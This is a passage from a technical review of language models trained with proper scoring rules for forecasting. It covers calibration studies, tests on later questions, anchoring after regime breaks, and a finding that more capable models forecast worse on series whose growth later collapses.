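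They then repeated these two conditions with three random seeds each, and some of the differences faded. The ECE ranged from 0.031 to 0.063 under the log reward and from 0.059 to 0.073 under the Brier reward, so the worst log run was less well calibrated than the best Brier run. The average Brier scores were 0.165 and 0.166. The average AUC was identical, so the Brier reward no longer had the lead it showed in the first table. The differences in noise and information remained. This is compatible with the identical AUC, since noise scrambles the order of forecasts and can cancel the benefit of better information.

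Taking the median of five forecasts from the untrained model lowered its Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179, about a third as much as training did. Its ECE fell only from 0.110 to 0.107, because taking the median doesn't remove a bias that all five forecasts share.

Platt scaling, a common form of recalibration, corrects the bias by multiplying the log odds of each forecast by one number and adding another, both fitted to known outcomes. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applies it to four untrained and three trained models. It lowered the untrained models' Brier scores by 0.077 to 0.102, which removed most of their deficit, but lowered the trained models' scores by only 0.001 to 0.007. So most of the untrained models' deficit on this test came from poor use of the probability scale. The correction needed known outcomes from the same subject area,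 but training on a scoring rule also needs known outcomes.

Turtel and colleagues compared their trained models only with the untrained model, which they had not recalibrated. Recalibrating it would probably have achieved much of the same reduction in bias, so training would have had a smaller advantage, from added information and reduced noise. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, calls for the missing comparison of scoring-rule training with an external calibrator on the same model, data and computing budget.

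### Tests on later questions

Turtel and colleagues do not say, in the paper or its appendices, how they split the questions into training and test sets, or whether the 965 test questions come from later dates than the training questions. The whole set spans July 2024 to January 2026. They write that they followed the procedures of *Future-as-Label* for building questions and preventing leaks. That earlier study split its questions by date.

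If the questions were split at random, training and test questions come from the same months and sometimes concern the same story, so the test can't measure how calibration holds up over time. For example, a model rewarded for doubting that Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire by one deadline has learned something about a test question with the next deadline. If the questions were split by date and are spread evenly over time, the test covers roughly the last two months. Good results would then show only that calibration held up over that short stretch, during which the relation between evidence and outcomes may not have changed at all.

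Other studies did use later test questions. One of the newest, *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), trained a web-searching model on 2,113 Polymarket questions. The table shows results before and after training.

| Study | Model | Test questions | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 500 made from news | 0.173 → 0.060 | 0.243 → 0.198 |
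| Same study | Qwen3-32B | 293 from Metaculus | 0.218 → 0.104 | 0.247 → 0.179 |
| Turtel and colleagues, Polymarket study | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.089 → 0.062 | 0.215 → 0.190 |
| Afifi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B | 265 from Polymarket | 0.185 → 0.128 | 0.254 after training |

The training forecasts in *Future-as-Label* run to 30 January 2025 and the test forecasts start on 1 February, so the two sets are barely separated in time. Some training questions still had several weeks to run, so their outcomes could fall inside the test period. Still, the second test set is a useful check, because people on the forecasting site Metaculus wrote its questions independently of the company's software. Calibration improved there too, although the remaining error was larger. Neither a bigger model nor repeated sampling matched the training. Qwen3-235B, with seven times as many parameters,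 had an ECE of 0.170 on the news questions and 0.191 on Metaculus. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model made the ECE slightly worse on both sets.

The Polymarket study from 2025 used a stricter split, in which every test forecast was dated after the last training question resolved. Its best Brier score came from combining seven forecasts from a model trained with ReMax on the 10,000 market questions plus 100,000 generated ones, so averaging may account for some of the improvement. An earlier ReMax model, trained on the market questions alone, had a Brier score of 0.199 and an ECE of 0.067. The model trained with modified GRPO on the larger set had the lowest ECE of any trained model, 0.054. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, had an ECE of 0.093.

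The prediction market did better than any of the models, with a Brier score of 0.151 and an ECE of 0.043 on the same questions at the same moments. The models' forecasts may still have contained information that the market price didn't reflect. In a simulation where each model bets one share on every question, the seven-forecast combination earned about 10 percent on its stakes, nearly all of it from questions that the market priced between 40 and 60 percent. But every model in the simulation made a profit, including the untrained one, so the profit is weak evidence that the training helped.

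Afifi and colleagues also tested their model on questions dated after all the training ones, but their results are much less encouraging. They present the trained model as ahead of every frontier model they tested, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but it scored 0.254 and Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, a gap too small to rank the two on 265 questions. Answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, better than both. The questions were hard, because the researchers kept only those that the market priced between 10 and 90 percent, but the market prices still scored about 0.19.

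The improvement in ECE in that study is also less certain than it looks. The untrained model gave forecasts for only 79 percent of the questions, and the trained model for nearly all of them. Each ECE covers only the forecasts that model gave, so the two figures are based on different sets of questions. With 265 questions in ten bins, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated forecaster an ECE of around 0.07. Afifi and colleagues found that ECE fell by a similar proportion in two other setups, one where the model could see the market price and one where it could not search. This makes a real improvement more likely, though a model can become better calibrated and still be a poor forecaster.

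*AlphaBet*, the other system that learns to search, improved more clearly. Ye and colleagues trained it on forecasts dated August 2025 to February 2026 and tested it on 230 events from March to May 2026. Its Brier score (here the sum of squared errors over all possible answers, with a maximum of 2) fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Spreading the probability evenly over the answers would have scored 0.771. The share of questions on which its top answer was right rose from 41.6 to 50.5 percent. Ye and colleagues also had the trained and untrained models forecast from each other's evidence. They found that training had improved both the search and the use of the evidence, so part of the gain came from better information.

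### OpenForecaster and questions of fact

Chandak and colleagues tested whether calibration carries over to other subjects. They trained their model, OpenForecaster 8B, on the open-ended news questions described earlier, which cover events up to April 2025. They then tested it on 302 questions that resolved between May and August 2025, taken from five news outlets that supplied no training questions. The model gives one answer and a confidence for each question. They scored it with the same formula as the RLCR reward described earlier, so higher is better and a confidence of 0 always scores 0.

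On the news questions, training improved both accuracy and calibration, and the small model overtook GPT-OSS-120B on this score. Calibration also improved on three question sets unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (short facts), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (a broad set of exam questions). The model answered these without looking anything up. So besides learning the base rate of news events, it had become better at judging when its own answers were likely to be wrong.

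Calibration on ordinary held-out questions is a different skill from detecting that the world has changed. A war or a change of government doesn't alter the answer to a physics question, and a model can assign low confidence where its memory has gaps while still relying on patterns that no longer hold.

Calibration also did not carry over between question formats. In a separate comparison with 20,000 training questions per run, training on yes-or-no questions alone raised the score on open-ended questions only from −0.009 to 0.004, while training on open-ended questions raised it to 0.086. Training on open-ended questions alone did not improve results on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The model did well on both formats only when Chandak and colleagues trained it on both, in separate batches.

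The choice of reward mattered here too. Rewarding accuracy alone pushed the score below zero, which is worse than giving every answer a confidence of 0. With the Brier reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40 percent of its responses. Adding a point for accuracy, as the final model's reward does, cut this to about 4 percent.

They also checked whether the model's probabilities were consistent with each other, using unresolved questions about events up to 2028. The negation check, for example, tests whether a model that gives an event a 30 percent chance also gives a 70 percent chance that it won't happen. Their main text reports improvements of 44 and 19 percent on two measures of inconsistency, but the improvements in their detailed results average only 15 and 4 percent. On the negation check, the trained model was 46 percent worse than the original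 on one measure and 37 percent worse on the other. A model can be well calibrated over a set of questions and still give inconsistent probabilities.

Chandak and colleagues, unusually, report their results by month. From May to August, accuracy and the Brier-type score both declined gradually for the models they tested, but the trained models stayed ahead of their untrained versions throughout. They had expected a decline, reasoning that events further in the future are harder to predict. However, the models could read news up to a month before each question resolved, so the decline more likely came from their background knowledge getting older. The mix of questions may also have shifted, and only 47 of the 302 questions fell in August. They do not report calibration by month, so calibration could have held steady while the forecasts became less informative.

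The researchers chose their reward and other design features using 207 questions from July 2025, in the middle of the test period. The model never trained on those questions, but they picked a design that suited that period, which weakens the separation in time between training and testing.

### The Mantic study and Levy's experiments

Mantic, writing with Thinking Machines, also trained GPT-OSS-120B, using the Brier reward on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions. It reports Metaculus's baseline score, a rescaled log score that gives 0 for a forecast of 50 percent and 100 for perfect foresight. On questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. A constant forecast of 18.8 percent, the rate of yes outcomes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3.

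Mantic does not report calibration error, so the gain could come from calibration, information or both. Training improved the model's score by about 7 points when it had a prepared summary of evidence and tools for describing when an event might happen. Without them, the model gained only 3 points and never reached the level at which the better-equipped model had started.

The training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, so the test quarter lies inside the training period. The model had already received rewards for forecasting events that happened months after the ones in the test. A reward for a question about September can reveal how a dispute in May turned out. Although the test questions were new to the model, the result provides little evidence about how it would handle a change it had not yet seen.

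Levy had one success and one failure. In the successful case, Levy trained small models on market prices from 512 of the busiest markets on Polymarket, and measured the average log score a forecast would earn if events happened at the market's probabilities. The score rose from −1.66 to −0.42 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from about −1.0 to between −0.3 and −0.4 for models with 3 and 7 billion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62. A constant forecast of 50 percent would have scored −0.69, better than any of the small models before training, so much of the gain came from correcting very bad forecasts. Agreement with the market also raises the score, even when the market is wrong.

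When Levy trained on actual outcomes instead, with old Wikipedia pages as evidence, the models ended up predicting 50 percent for every question. Predicting 50 percent always gives a Brier score of 0.25, and it is badly calibrated unless half of the events occur. On the test set of the five-rule comparison, for example, it would have an ECE of 0.215.

Levy's explanation is that single outcomes are too noisy for training at this scale, and a side experiment with school arithmetic supports it. The problems had answers between 25 and 75. One model received a reward for being close to the right answer. Another received a reward based on a weighted coin flip, which came up "yes" 60 percent of the time when the right answer was 60. After 512 problems, the first model was right about 75 percent of the time. The second averaged 65 percent over repeated runs, slightly less than a model rewarded only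 for correct formatting.

In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets two choices. The first was not separating the training and validation questions by date, although in Levy's later experience this makes no difference. The second, more serious choice was to keep GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which distorts the incentive to report honest probabilities. Levy accepts that this weakens the results from training on outcomes. The successful studies left out the division and mostly used larger models and many more questions. Levy's runs therefore show that the method can fail, but not which of these differences caused the failure.

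### How little a few breaks move the average

All of these tests average over hundreds of questions, most of which have nothing to do with any one upheaval, so large errors on the few affected questions barely change the result. Suppose that in the test of 965 questions, a sudden change has made ten events 60 percent likely, but the model still gives each of them 5 percent. Each error adds 0.55², or about 0.30, to the expected Brier score for that question. Averaged over all 965 questions, the ten errors add 0.003 to the Brier score, while training with the log reward improved it by 0.021. The model would have to make errors this large on about 66 questions to cancel that improvement. The ten errors also add at most 0.006 to the ECE, which differed by as much as 0.032 between three runs with the same reward.

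The average could even improve while the model got worse at handling breaks. For example, training might teach the model that most things don't happen, and so lower its forecasts for those ten events from 20 percent to 5 percent. The ten forecasts would then be much further from the truth, but this would add only 0.0015 to the overall Brier score, less than a tenth of the improvement from training.

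Some test periods included real upheavals. For example, the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran falls within both the Mantic and OpenForecaster test periods. Neither study reports separately on the questions the war affected, and there may have been too few to measure calibration. Even many such questions would provide limited evidence, because their outcomes all depend on the same war.

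## Why can an honest incentive still produce wrong probabilities after a change?

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for reporting its beliefs honestly, but it does not supply those beliefs. A language model gets its initial beliefs from its original training text, and reward training then fits them to the outcomes of the training questions. If events later start to follow a process that produced none of those outcomes, the scoring rule still rewards honest reporting, but the model's honest report is still based on what it learned before the change, so its probabilities can be wrong.

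### One forecast for two regimes

Suppose a certain kind of event happens 10 percent of the time in ordinary conditions and 60 percent of the time in a crisis. Crisis cases make up 2 percent of the training questions, and nothing in the prompts distinguishes them from the rest. The model has to give all the questions the same forecast, and the one with the best average score is the overall frequency:

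0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.11

Over the training questions, 11 percent is perfectly calibrated. Then a lasting crisis begins, and every new question has a 60 percent chance of resolving yes. The expected Brier score of the same forecast is now

0.6 × (1 − 0.11)² + 0.4 × 0.11² = 0.480

Reporting the new rate of 0.60 would give an expected score of 0.240, half the score expected from reporting 0.11. On the log score, reporting 0.11 instead of 0.60 increases the expected loss by 0.6 ln(0.6/0.11) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.89), or about 0.70 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

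| Forecast | Expected Brier score over the training mix | Expected Brier score after the break |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0980 | 0.490 |
| 0.11 | 0.0979 | 0.480 |
| 0.35 | 0.1555 | 0.303 |
| 0.60 | 0.3380 | 0.240 |

Including the crisis cases in training moved the best forecast by one percentage point, which barely helps after the change. Any forecast that would have helped much more scores clearly worse across the training data as a whole, so training moves the model away from it.

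A different scoring rule would not change this. Every strictly proper rule gives its best expected score at 0.11, because that is the true frequency among questions that look the same to the model.

Even if the prompts contain a clue, training offers little reward for using it. A model that separated the two kinds of question perfectly would lower its expected Brier score over the training mix by only 5 percent, from 0.0979 to 0.0930, though the same skill would halve its loss after the break.

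### When minimizing a loss gives calibration

The example assumed that training finds the best available forecast. In practice, training adjusts a limited model until its loss stops falling much. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) examines when this is enough for calibration. It shows that, for any strictly proper score, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no remapping of its forecasts lowers its expected loss. A remapping replaces each forecast with another number based only on the forecast itself, like the earlier relabelling of every 0.9 as 0.6.

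If events forecast at 0.9 happen 60 percent of the time, changing those forecasts to 0.6 lowers the loss, so a miscalibrated model can always be improved in this way. If the events happen 90 percent of the time, 0.9 is already the best single number for that group. A model that always forecasts the base rate can't be improved in this way either, since no other single number would do better.

The main theorem extends this to models that are only nearly calibrated. It allows only gradual remappings, in which the size of the correction never changes faster than the forecast itself. It also replaces ECE with smooth calibration error, which is the largest average of (y − p) · η(p) over all gradual functions η with values between −1 and 1. For the Brier score,

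(smooth calibration error)² ≤ largest possible saving ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

If no gradual remapping can lower a model's Brier score by more than 0.0025, for example, its smooth calibration error is at most 0.05.

A model can minimize a proper loss and still fail the test if it is too simple to perform the remapping it needs. Błasiok and colleagues illustrate this with logistic regression, which turns a number x into a probability along an S-shaped curve. Half of their cases have the outcome "no", with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half have the outcome "yes", with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The outcome is therefore always "no" when x is below −1, always "yes" when x is above 1, and equally likely to be either in between.

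The correct probability jumps from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1, but an S-shaped curve has to rise smoothly. The curve with the lowest log loss rises from about 0.19 at x = −1 to about 0.81 at x = 1, although the correct probability is 0.5 throughout that range. When the curve forecasts 0.7, the event happens half the time. Logistic regression could also have produced a flat forecast of 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated here but has a higher log loss.

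Large neural networks can represent far more remappings, because a few extra layers can compute one. Błasiok and colleagues suggest this is why many are well calibrated, though they call the link to real networks heuristic. They also assume that training minimizes the loss over the whole distribution of cases, but in practice it uses a sample. Older image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly and were poorly calibrated on new images.

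Every average in the theorem is over one distribution of questions and outcomes. In the two-regime example, no remapping improves on 0.11 over the training mix, so the forecast is calibrated on that mix. After the break, replacing 0.11 with 0.60 would lower the Brier score by 0.240, and the smooth calibration error is 0.49. The model hasn't changed, and it could not have learned that remapping from its training data.

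### Which changes spoil calibration

Some changes leave calibration intact. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, study changes in the mix of cases where the same evidence still implies the same probabilities. Under such a change, a calibrated model stays calibrated if and only if the average true probability among the cases that receive each forecast stays the same.

Suppose the prompts in the two-regime example did contain a clue to the crisis. A model that did not use the clue would forecast 0.11 for both calm and crisis questions. If crisis questions became more common, the true frequency would rise above 0.11 and the model would no longer be calibrated. A model that used the clue would forecast 0.10 for calm questions and 0.60 for crisis questions. It would stay calibrated however common crises became, because each forecast would cover only one kind of question.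 Testing calibration on the training mix would not distinguish the two models, although their Brier scores would differ slightly.

Models can also be poorly calibrated on rare cases without any change over time. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026) trained three types of model to forecast British wind speeds, from simple formulas to flexible neural networks. None was calibrated for extreme winds, not even the most flexible. Adding a penalty for errors on extremes helped, but it made forecasts of ordinary winds worse. A larger model may therefore perform well on average and still be unreliable in the unusual conditions where people most need it.

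Language models are first trained on the log score of each next word, and their predictions also get worse when the distribution of text changes. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained small models on web text from one year at a time and tested them on text from other years. They compared each model's loss with that of a model trained on text from the test year. The gap grew with the number of years between training and test, and it was larger when models trained on earlier text predicted later text than the other way round.

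Part of this drift comes from how people collect the text. The sharpest change in subject matter came in 2017, when the web archive behind all three collections expanded its coverage. Log loss can also rise because the text contains new names and topics, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. Later data are not always harder. On date-labeled benchmarks, GPT-5.6 did better on more recent news questions but worse on more recent scientific citations.

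### Thousands of questions, a few breaks

Two features of the training could also keep forecasts close to old rates. This is an inference from how the method works, and none of the training studies described so far isolates the effect of either feature.

A large set of questions may cover very few independent changes. Paleka and colleagues point out that many questions from the same period depend on the same event. For example, whether the US government would resume collecting student loan payments in 2025 depended partly on who won the 2024 presidential election. They describe this as a problem for tests, because a forecaster can do well on hundreds of questions by guessing one election correctly. The same problem affects training. The 5,120 training questions in *Future-as-Label*, by Turtel and colleagues, come from seven months that included one US presidential election.

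Suppose some kind of break has a 5 percent chance of happening in any given period, and 100 questions in each period depend on it. A model trained on a single period will most likely see 100 questions resolve no, and the forecast that fits them best is 0. One time in twenty it will see 100 resolve yes, and the best fit is 1. On a new period, the expected Brier score of a forecast learned this way is 0.095, twice the 0.0475 that a constant forecast of 5 percent would earn. If the true chance is q and training covers n independent periods, forecasting the observed frequency has an expected score of

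q(1 − q)(1 + 1/n)

The formula doesn't include the number of questions per period. Ten thousand questions about one election provide no more information about how often elections produce upsets than one question would.

Models trained on short archives usually predict too little change, because most such archives contain no rare breaks. If a kind of break occurs at random about once every ten years, a 19-month archive like the one used to compare scoring rules has an 85 percent chance of containing none. The observed frequency would be correct on average across all the archives that history might have produced, but a developer trains on only one.

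When a break falls within the training period, the model may memorize it. Paleka and colleagues note that a model trained on events in date order already has information about earlier events when it reaches later ones. Once the model has learned who won an election from the first questions after it, it can answer many of the later questions from memory. Those later questions give it practice in forecasting under the new government, but very little in anticipating a change of government or noticing one in the news.

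The model's original training text offers some protection because it describes many wars, crashes and revolutions, from which the model can learn that long-stable arrangements sometimes collapse. But if none collapse during the training period, the reward favors lower forecasts of collapse, and enough of this training could push those forecasts below what the historical record warrants.

### Forecasts that training never samples

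The other possible source of anchoring is the group comparison, which can reward only forecasts the model produces. Suppose a crisis has raised the chance of an event to 60 percent, but all eight of the model's sampled forecasts are between 4 and 6 percent. The event then happens.

| Eight sampled forecasts | Brier advantage of the highest | Log advantage of the highest |
|---|---|---|
| Four at 0.04, four at 0.06 | 0.019 | 0.20 |
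| Seven at 0.04, one at 0.06 | 0.033 | 0.35 |
| All at 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

A forecast of 0.60 would have had an expected Brier score about 0.30 better than a forecast of 0.05, but the model can't learn this from any response in the group. If all eight forecasts agree, the model learns nothing from the surprising outcome, because every response gets the same low reward and subtracting the average leaves zero. Supervised training on the word "yes" avoids this problem because it makes that word more likely even if the model gave it a probability of 5 percent every time.

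Narrow sampling slows learning but may not stop it. Each update makes the forecasts of 0.06 somewhat more common, and later samples may then include 0.07 or 0.08, but this takes many questions. If crisis questions were 2 percent of the 7,076 in the comparison of scoring rules, there would be about 142 of them, and one pass with eight samples each would produce 1,136 responses. A model that forecast more than 0.30 on such questions only once in a thousand responses would do so about once in the whole run.

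The log score's advantages in the table are more than ten times the Brier score's, but this does not make learning ten times faster. Turtel and colleagues trained their Polymarket models with AdamW, an optimizer that scales each parameter's update according to the size of its recent gradients, so multiplying every reward by ten would change the updates very little. How quickly a model learns from a surprise depends on how strong the surprise's signal is relative to the signals from other questions.

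For the widely spread forecasts in the earlier worked example, the log advantage was only about two and a half times the Brier advantage. By this rough comparison, the log score gives the surprise about four times as much relative weight as the Brier score. The same training setup also shrinks any update whose total gradient exceeds a fixed size, which would remove some of the extra weight when a batch contains a large surprise.

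The extra weight makes training noisier, as described earlier, which is one reason Afifi and colleagues chose the Brier score. Turtel and colleagues did not test whether any of their five rules helped a model learn from rare breaks, so an advantage for the log score here is only a possibility.

### How a model might learn to recognize breaks

The case for anchoring is weaker if a model can tell from current evidence that conditions have changed. Suppose the forecaster in the two-regime example also sees the outcomes of the ten most recent similar events, and that a crisis would affect all ten. The forecaster starts with a 2 percent probability that a crisis is under way. Each event that happens multiplies the odds of a crisis by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and each one that doesn't multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. If six of the ten events happened, the probability of a crisis rises to 97 percent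 and the best forecast is 0.59.

The scoring rule and the rarity of crises in training are unchanged, but the best forecast now changes after the break because the model has evidence that distinguishes the two regimes. Training on enough such cases would reward the model for learning both to forecast 0.11 when there is no evidence either way and to adjust that forecast as evidence arrives.

Neural networks can learn rules of this kind from the log score alone. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) generated sequences of zeros and ones in which the probability of a one jumped at hidden points. They trained several types of network, including the transformers used in most language models, to predict each next digit. They then froze the networks and tested them on new sequences.

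The best networks adapted to the jumps almost as well as exact Bayesian algorithms, which weigh the possible jump points by how well they explain the digits so far. When the jumps came at regular intervals, the networks learned to predict them in advance. So a proper score doesn't cause anchoring by itself. When breaks are common enough in training and can be detected in the model's input, a model has to check for them to get the best score.

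The result holds only if the network can represent the best predictor and training finds it. It is also not guaranteed once the breaks follow a different pattern from those in training. When Genewein and colleagues tested some networks on sequences whose breaks followed an unfamiliar pattern, the networks mostly behaved like the exact algorithms designed for the old pattern, which were no longer optimal. The experiments also used artificial sequences, which researchers can generate in any number, whereas a news archive contains only the breaks that happened.

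This works with news only if the articles the model reads before its forecast date contain signs of a break, and those signs mean roughly the same thing next time. If troops gathering at a border led to invasion in the training data but are a bluff in the next crisis, the learned response will be wrong. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of recalibrating AI judges, gives similar conditions for correcting old data to match a new mix of cases: the same evidence must still imply the same probability, and the old data must include the kinds of evidence found in the new.

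The training data would also need false alarms, such as threatened strikes that never happened, or the model could learn to treat every warning as a break. And its sampled forecasts would have to vary enough for training to reinforce the ones in which it responded correctly to the warning.

Small breaks may be the most promising source of such lessons. A few years of news contain few wars or financial crises, but many resignations, takeovers and court rulings that ended a long-standing state of affairs. A model could learn from these when to trust an announcement over a base rate, then apply the lesson to larger changes. This depends on large breaks giving similar warnings to small ones, which a currency collapse or a pandemic may not do.

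The results of *Future-as-Label* partially support this possibility. All but about the last ten days of its training period came before the change of US president on 20 January 2025, and all of its test forecasts came after it. The improvement in calibration therefore persisted through a political change. But Turtel and colleagues don't report separate results for the questions that the new administration affected. The model may have learned to recognize change, or it may have learned a general correction to its probabilities that happened to suit both periods.

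## How do language models forecast series whose trend later breaks?

The most capable language models have sometimes given the worst forecasts for series that grow faster and faster and then stop growing. This is only indirect evidence about models trained on scoring rules, because the models tested were general-purpose. Nobody appears to have published a test of a model trained on a scoring rule on series whose trend later breaks. Turtel and colleagues, for instance, tested their five scoring rules on yes-or-no questions from the news.

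Merrill, Lee and Karger published the main experiments in May 2026. They ranked 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many public benchmarks. They then tested whether higher-ranked models also forecast better, using a rank correlation, which is +1 if the more capable model always forecasts better and −1 if it always forecasts worse.

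### Treasuries that grow and collapse

One set of forecasts concerns Freeciv, the strategy game in ForecastBench-Sim, a version of the benchmark that Lee and colleagues described in June 2026. The computer plays a game to turn 60 and produces a report of about 300 lines, with each civilization's cities, technologies, territory and treasury at five-turn intervals and a log of events. The model reads the report and forecasts a quantity every 30 turns from turn 90 to turn 270, giving the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles each time. If the model is calibrated, the outcome should fall below its 90th percentile 90 percent of the time. The researchers turn the five values into a full distribution and score it with the CRPS, where lower is better. The 11 games yield 330 questions at each horizon. The nine models they checked made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60, so misreading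 the report doesn't explain the forecast errors.

In one game, the treasury of the Komi civilization grew from 190 gold at turn 50 to 220 at turn 55 and 261 at turn 60. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate as in the last five turns, it would hold more than 120,000 gold by turn 240. The benchmark uses 2,000 gold as the full range when it scales treasury errors. Treasuries in these games usually collapse, and in 91 percent of cases the treasury ended up more than 40 percent below its peak.

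At turn 90, the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.67, so the stronger models forecast better. By turn 270 it was −0.42. The correlation reversed for all four quantities that can fall by a lot (treasury, territory, population and number of cities), but not for the number of technologies, which can't fall, or for the overall score.

Much of the negative overall correlation came from treasury, the only quantity whose own correlation at turn 270 was negative and statistically significant (−0.46). Without treasury, the overall correlation weakened to −0.26, which could be chance. The reversal remained when Merrill and colleagues kept only one model from each release to avoid counting near-identical models several times. The correlation was then between −0.55 and −0.68, depending on whether they kept the weakest or the strongest model. Their confidence intervals account for the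 choice of models but not for the choice of games, and 11 games is a small sample.

### Curved growth and straight lines

To find out which feature of a series causes the reversal, Merrill and colleagues generated artificial epidemics. In their model, everyone is susceptible, infected or recovered, and the number of new infections each day is

β × S × I / N

where S people are susceptible, I are infected, N is the population and β measures how easily the disease spreads. At first almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow by a nearly constant factor each day. Growth slows as fewer susceptible people remain. The researchers also cut β by 30 to 70 percent on some day between 70 and 149, as a lockdown might.

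The forecasting models received the first 60 daily counts, unlabelled, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. With mid-range settings and a population of one million, the epidemic reaches about 6,300 new infections a day by day 60. Thirty more days of the same growth would bring 2.8 million new infections a day, nearly three times the population. But the unlabelled numbers give a forecaster no indication that population size limits the growth.

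On these series the correlation was −0.62. When Merrill and colleagues replaced the accelerating growth with linear growth, followed by the same kind of crash, the correlation became +0.61. It was +0.70 when the drop was permanent. So a crash alone doesn't make the stronger models worse. The paper reports the correlation for the temporary crash inconsistently, as +0.52 in one place and null in another, but never as negative.

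They did not test series in which accelerating growth continues, because they thought it would add nothing. But such a test would have shown whether the stronger models forecast much better when growth continues. If so, it may be reasonable for them to predict continued growth, despite their large errors when it stops.

### Epidemics, house prices and currencies

The reversal also appeared in several real datasets.

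| Series | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Freeciv, turn 90 | +0.67 |
| Freeciv, turn 270 | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth, temporary crash | +0.61 |
| Straight-line growth, permanent drop | +0.70 |
| COVID-19 cases, 60 country series | −0.51 |
| US measles cases, 16 weeks ahead | −0.40 |

House prices in 19 metropolitan areas and prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation showed the same pattern, but Merrill and colleagues consider these results only suggestive because there are so few series. They found no relation in either direction for influenza. Flu outbreaks also grow quickly and then peak, so this shape alone can't cause the reversal.

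The COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series were chosen because a break had occurred, so they can show that the failure exists but not how often a user would encounter it. The measles data are broader, covering 1,339 outbreaks in US states and territories between 1928 and 1962, before there was a vaccine. But Lee and colleagues point out in their November 2026 paper that the selection used the complete season to place every forecast date before the peak, whereas a real forecaster would not know that the peak was still to come.

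The measles correlation also depends heavily on three models from the French company Mistral, which were among the best forecasters despite their middling capability. Without them, the correlation falls to −0.20, which could easily be chance. Two of the three are the same model under different names.

### A better Brier score and a worse CRPS

On yes-or-no questions about the same Freeciv games, stronger models forecast better (correlation +0.45). To check that the type of question wasn't responsible, Merrill and colleagues took the five-value forecasts for the four quantities that can fall and read off the probability that each outcome would exceed its median across the games. The Brier score of those probabilities improved with capability (+0.50), while the CRPS of the same forecasts got worse (−0.51).

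Suppose a region has 100 cases a week, and two forecasters predict next month's weekly count. The count turns out to be 150, so a question about whether it will exceed 120 resolves yes.

| Forecast | 100 cases | 200 cases | Highest value | Probability of exceeding 120 | Brier score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40% | 50% | 10% on 300 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 27 |
| Bold | 20% | 70% | 10% on 5,000 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 82 |

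The bold forecast is four times better than the cautious one on the Brier score but three times worse on the CRPS, which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. For thresholds between 300 and 5,000, the cautious forecast correctly gives no chance of exceeding the threshold. The bold forecast gives a 10 percent chance, which adds 0.01 to its CRPS at each of the 4,700 whole-number thresholds in that range, for a total of 47.

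The measles forecasts followed this pattern. Merrill and colleagues computed Brier scores at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of outcomes, and the scores improved with capability at every one. The extra penalty in the CRPS therefore probably comes from thresholds above almost every outcome, where the stronger models still gave some probability to much larger epidemics. Merrill and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts with the CRPS, the log score or Brier scores at several high thresholds. Their measles result suggests that even the 90th percentile would be too low a threshold to reveal the problem.

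One outcome can't show that the bold forecast was unreasonable. If the count had reached 5,000, the bold forecast would have had a CRPS of 3,892 and the cautious one 4,797. If 150 and 5,000 were the only possible outcomes, the bold forecast would have the better expected CRPS whenever the chance of 5,000 was above about 6 percent. A dataset in which every series broke contains no outcomes like 5,000, so the bold forecast always scores worse on it, even if 10 percent was the right probability for such an outcome at the time. The Freeciv questions are better evidence on this point because nobody selected those games for their crashes.

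### Why the highest percentile matters most

Merrill and colleagues scored each of the five values separately and traced the loss to the 90th percentile. The standard score for a single percentile is the pinball loss. For the 90th percentile, it equals 0.9 times the gap between outcome and forecast when the outcome is higher, and 0.1 times the gap when the outcome is lower. If the outcome is 150, a 90th percentile of 300 gives a loss of 15 and one of 5,000 gives a loss of 485.

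More capable models set this percentile higher, in line with the growth in their data, while the 10th percentile stayed about where it was. The gap between the 10th percentile and the median also widened, which suggests the median rose too. So the stronger models gave wider forecasts that extended further upwards, and were no more certain than the weaker models.

Raising the 90th percentile brought the stronger models closer to calibration. For the four Freeciv quantities that can decrease, 61 percent of outcomes at turn 270 were below the 90th percentile, averaged over all models. For measles at 16 weeks, 21 percent were. In both cases, the more capable models were closer to the correct 90 percent. Calibration of a percentile depends only on how often outcomes are below it, while the CRPS also depends on how far away they are. A model can therefore raise its 90th percentile enough to correct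 the frequency but, on a few series, raise it so far that its average CRPS gets worse.

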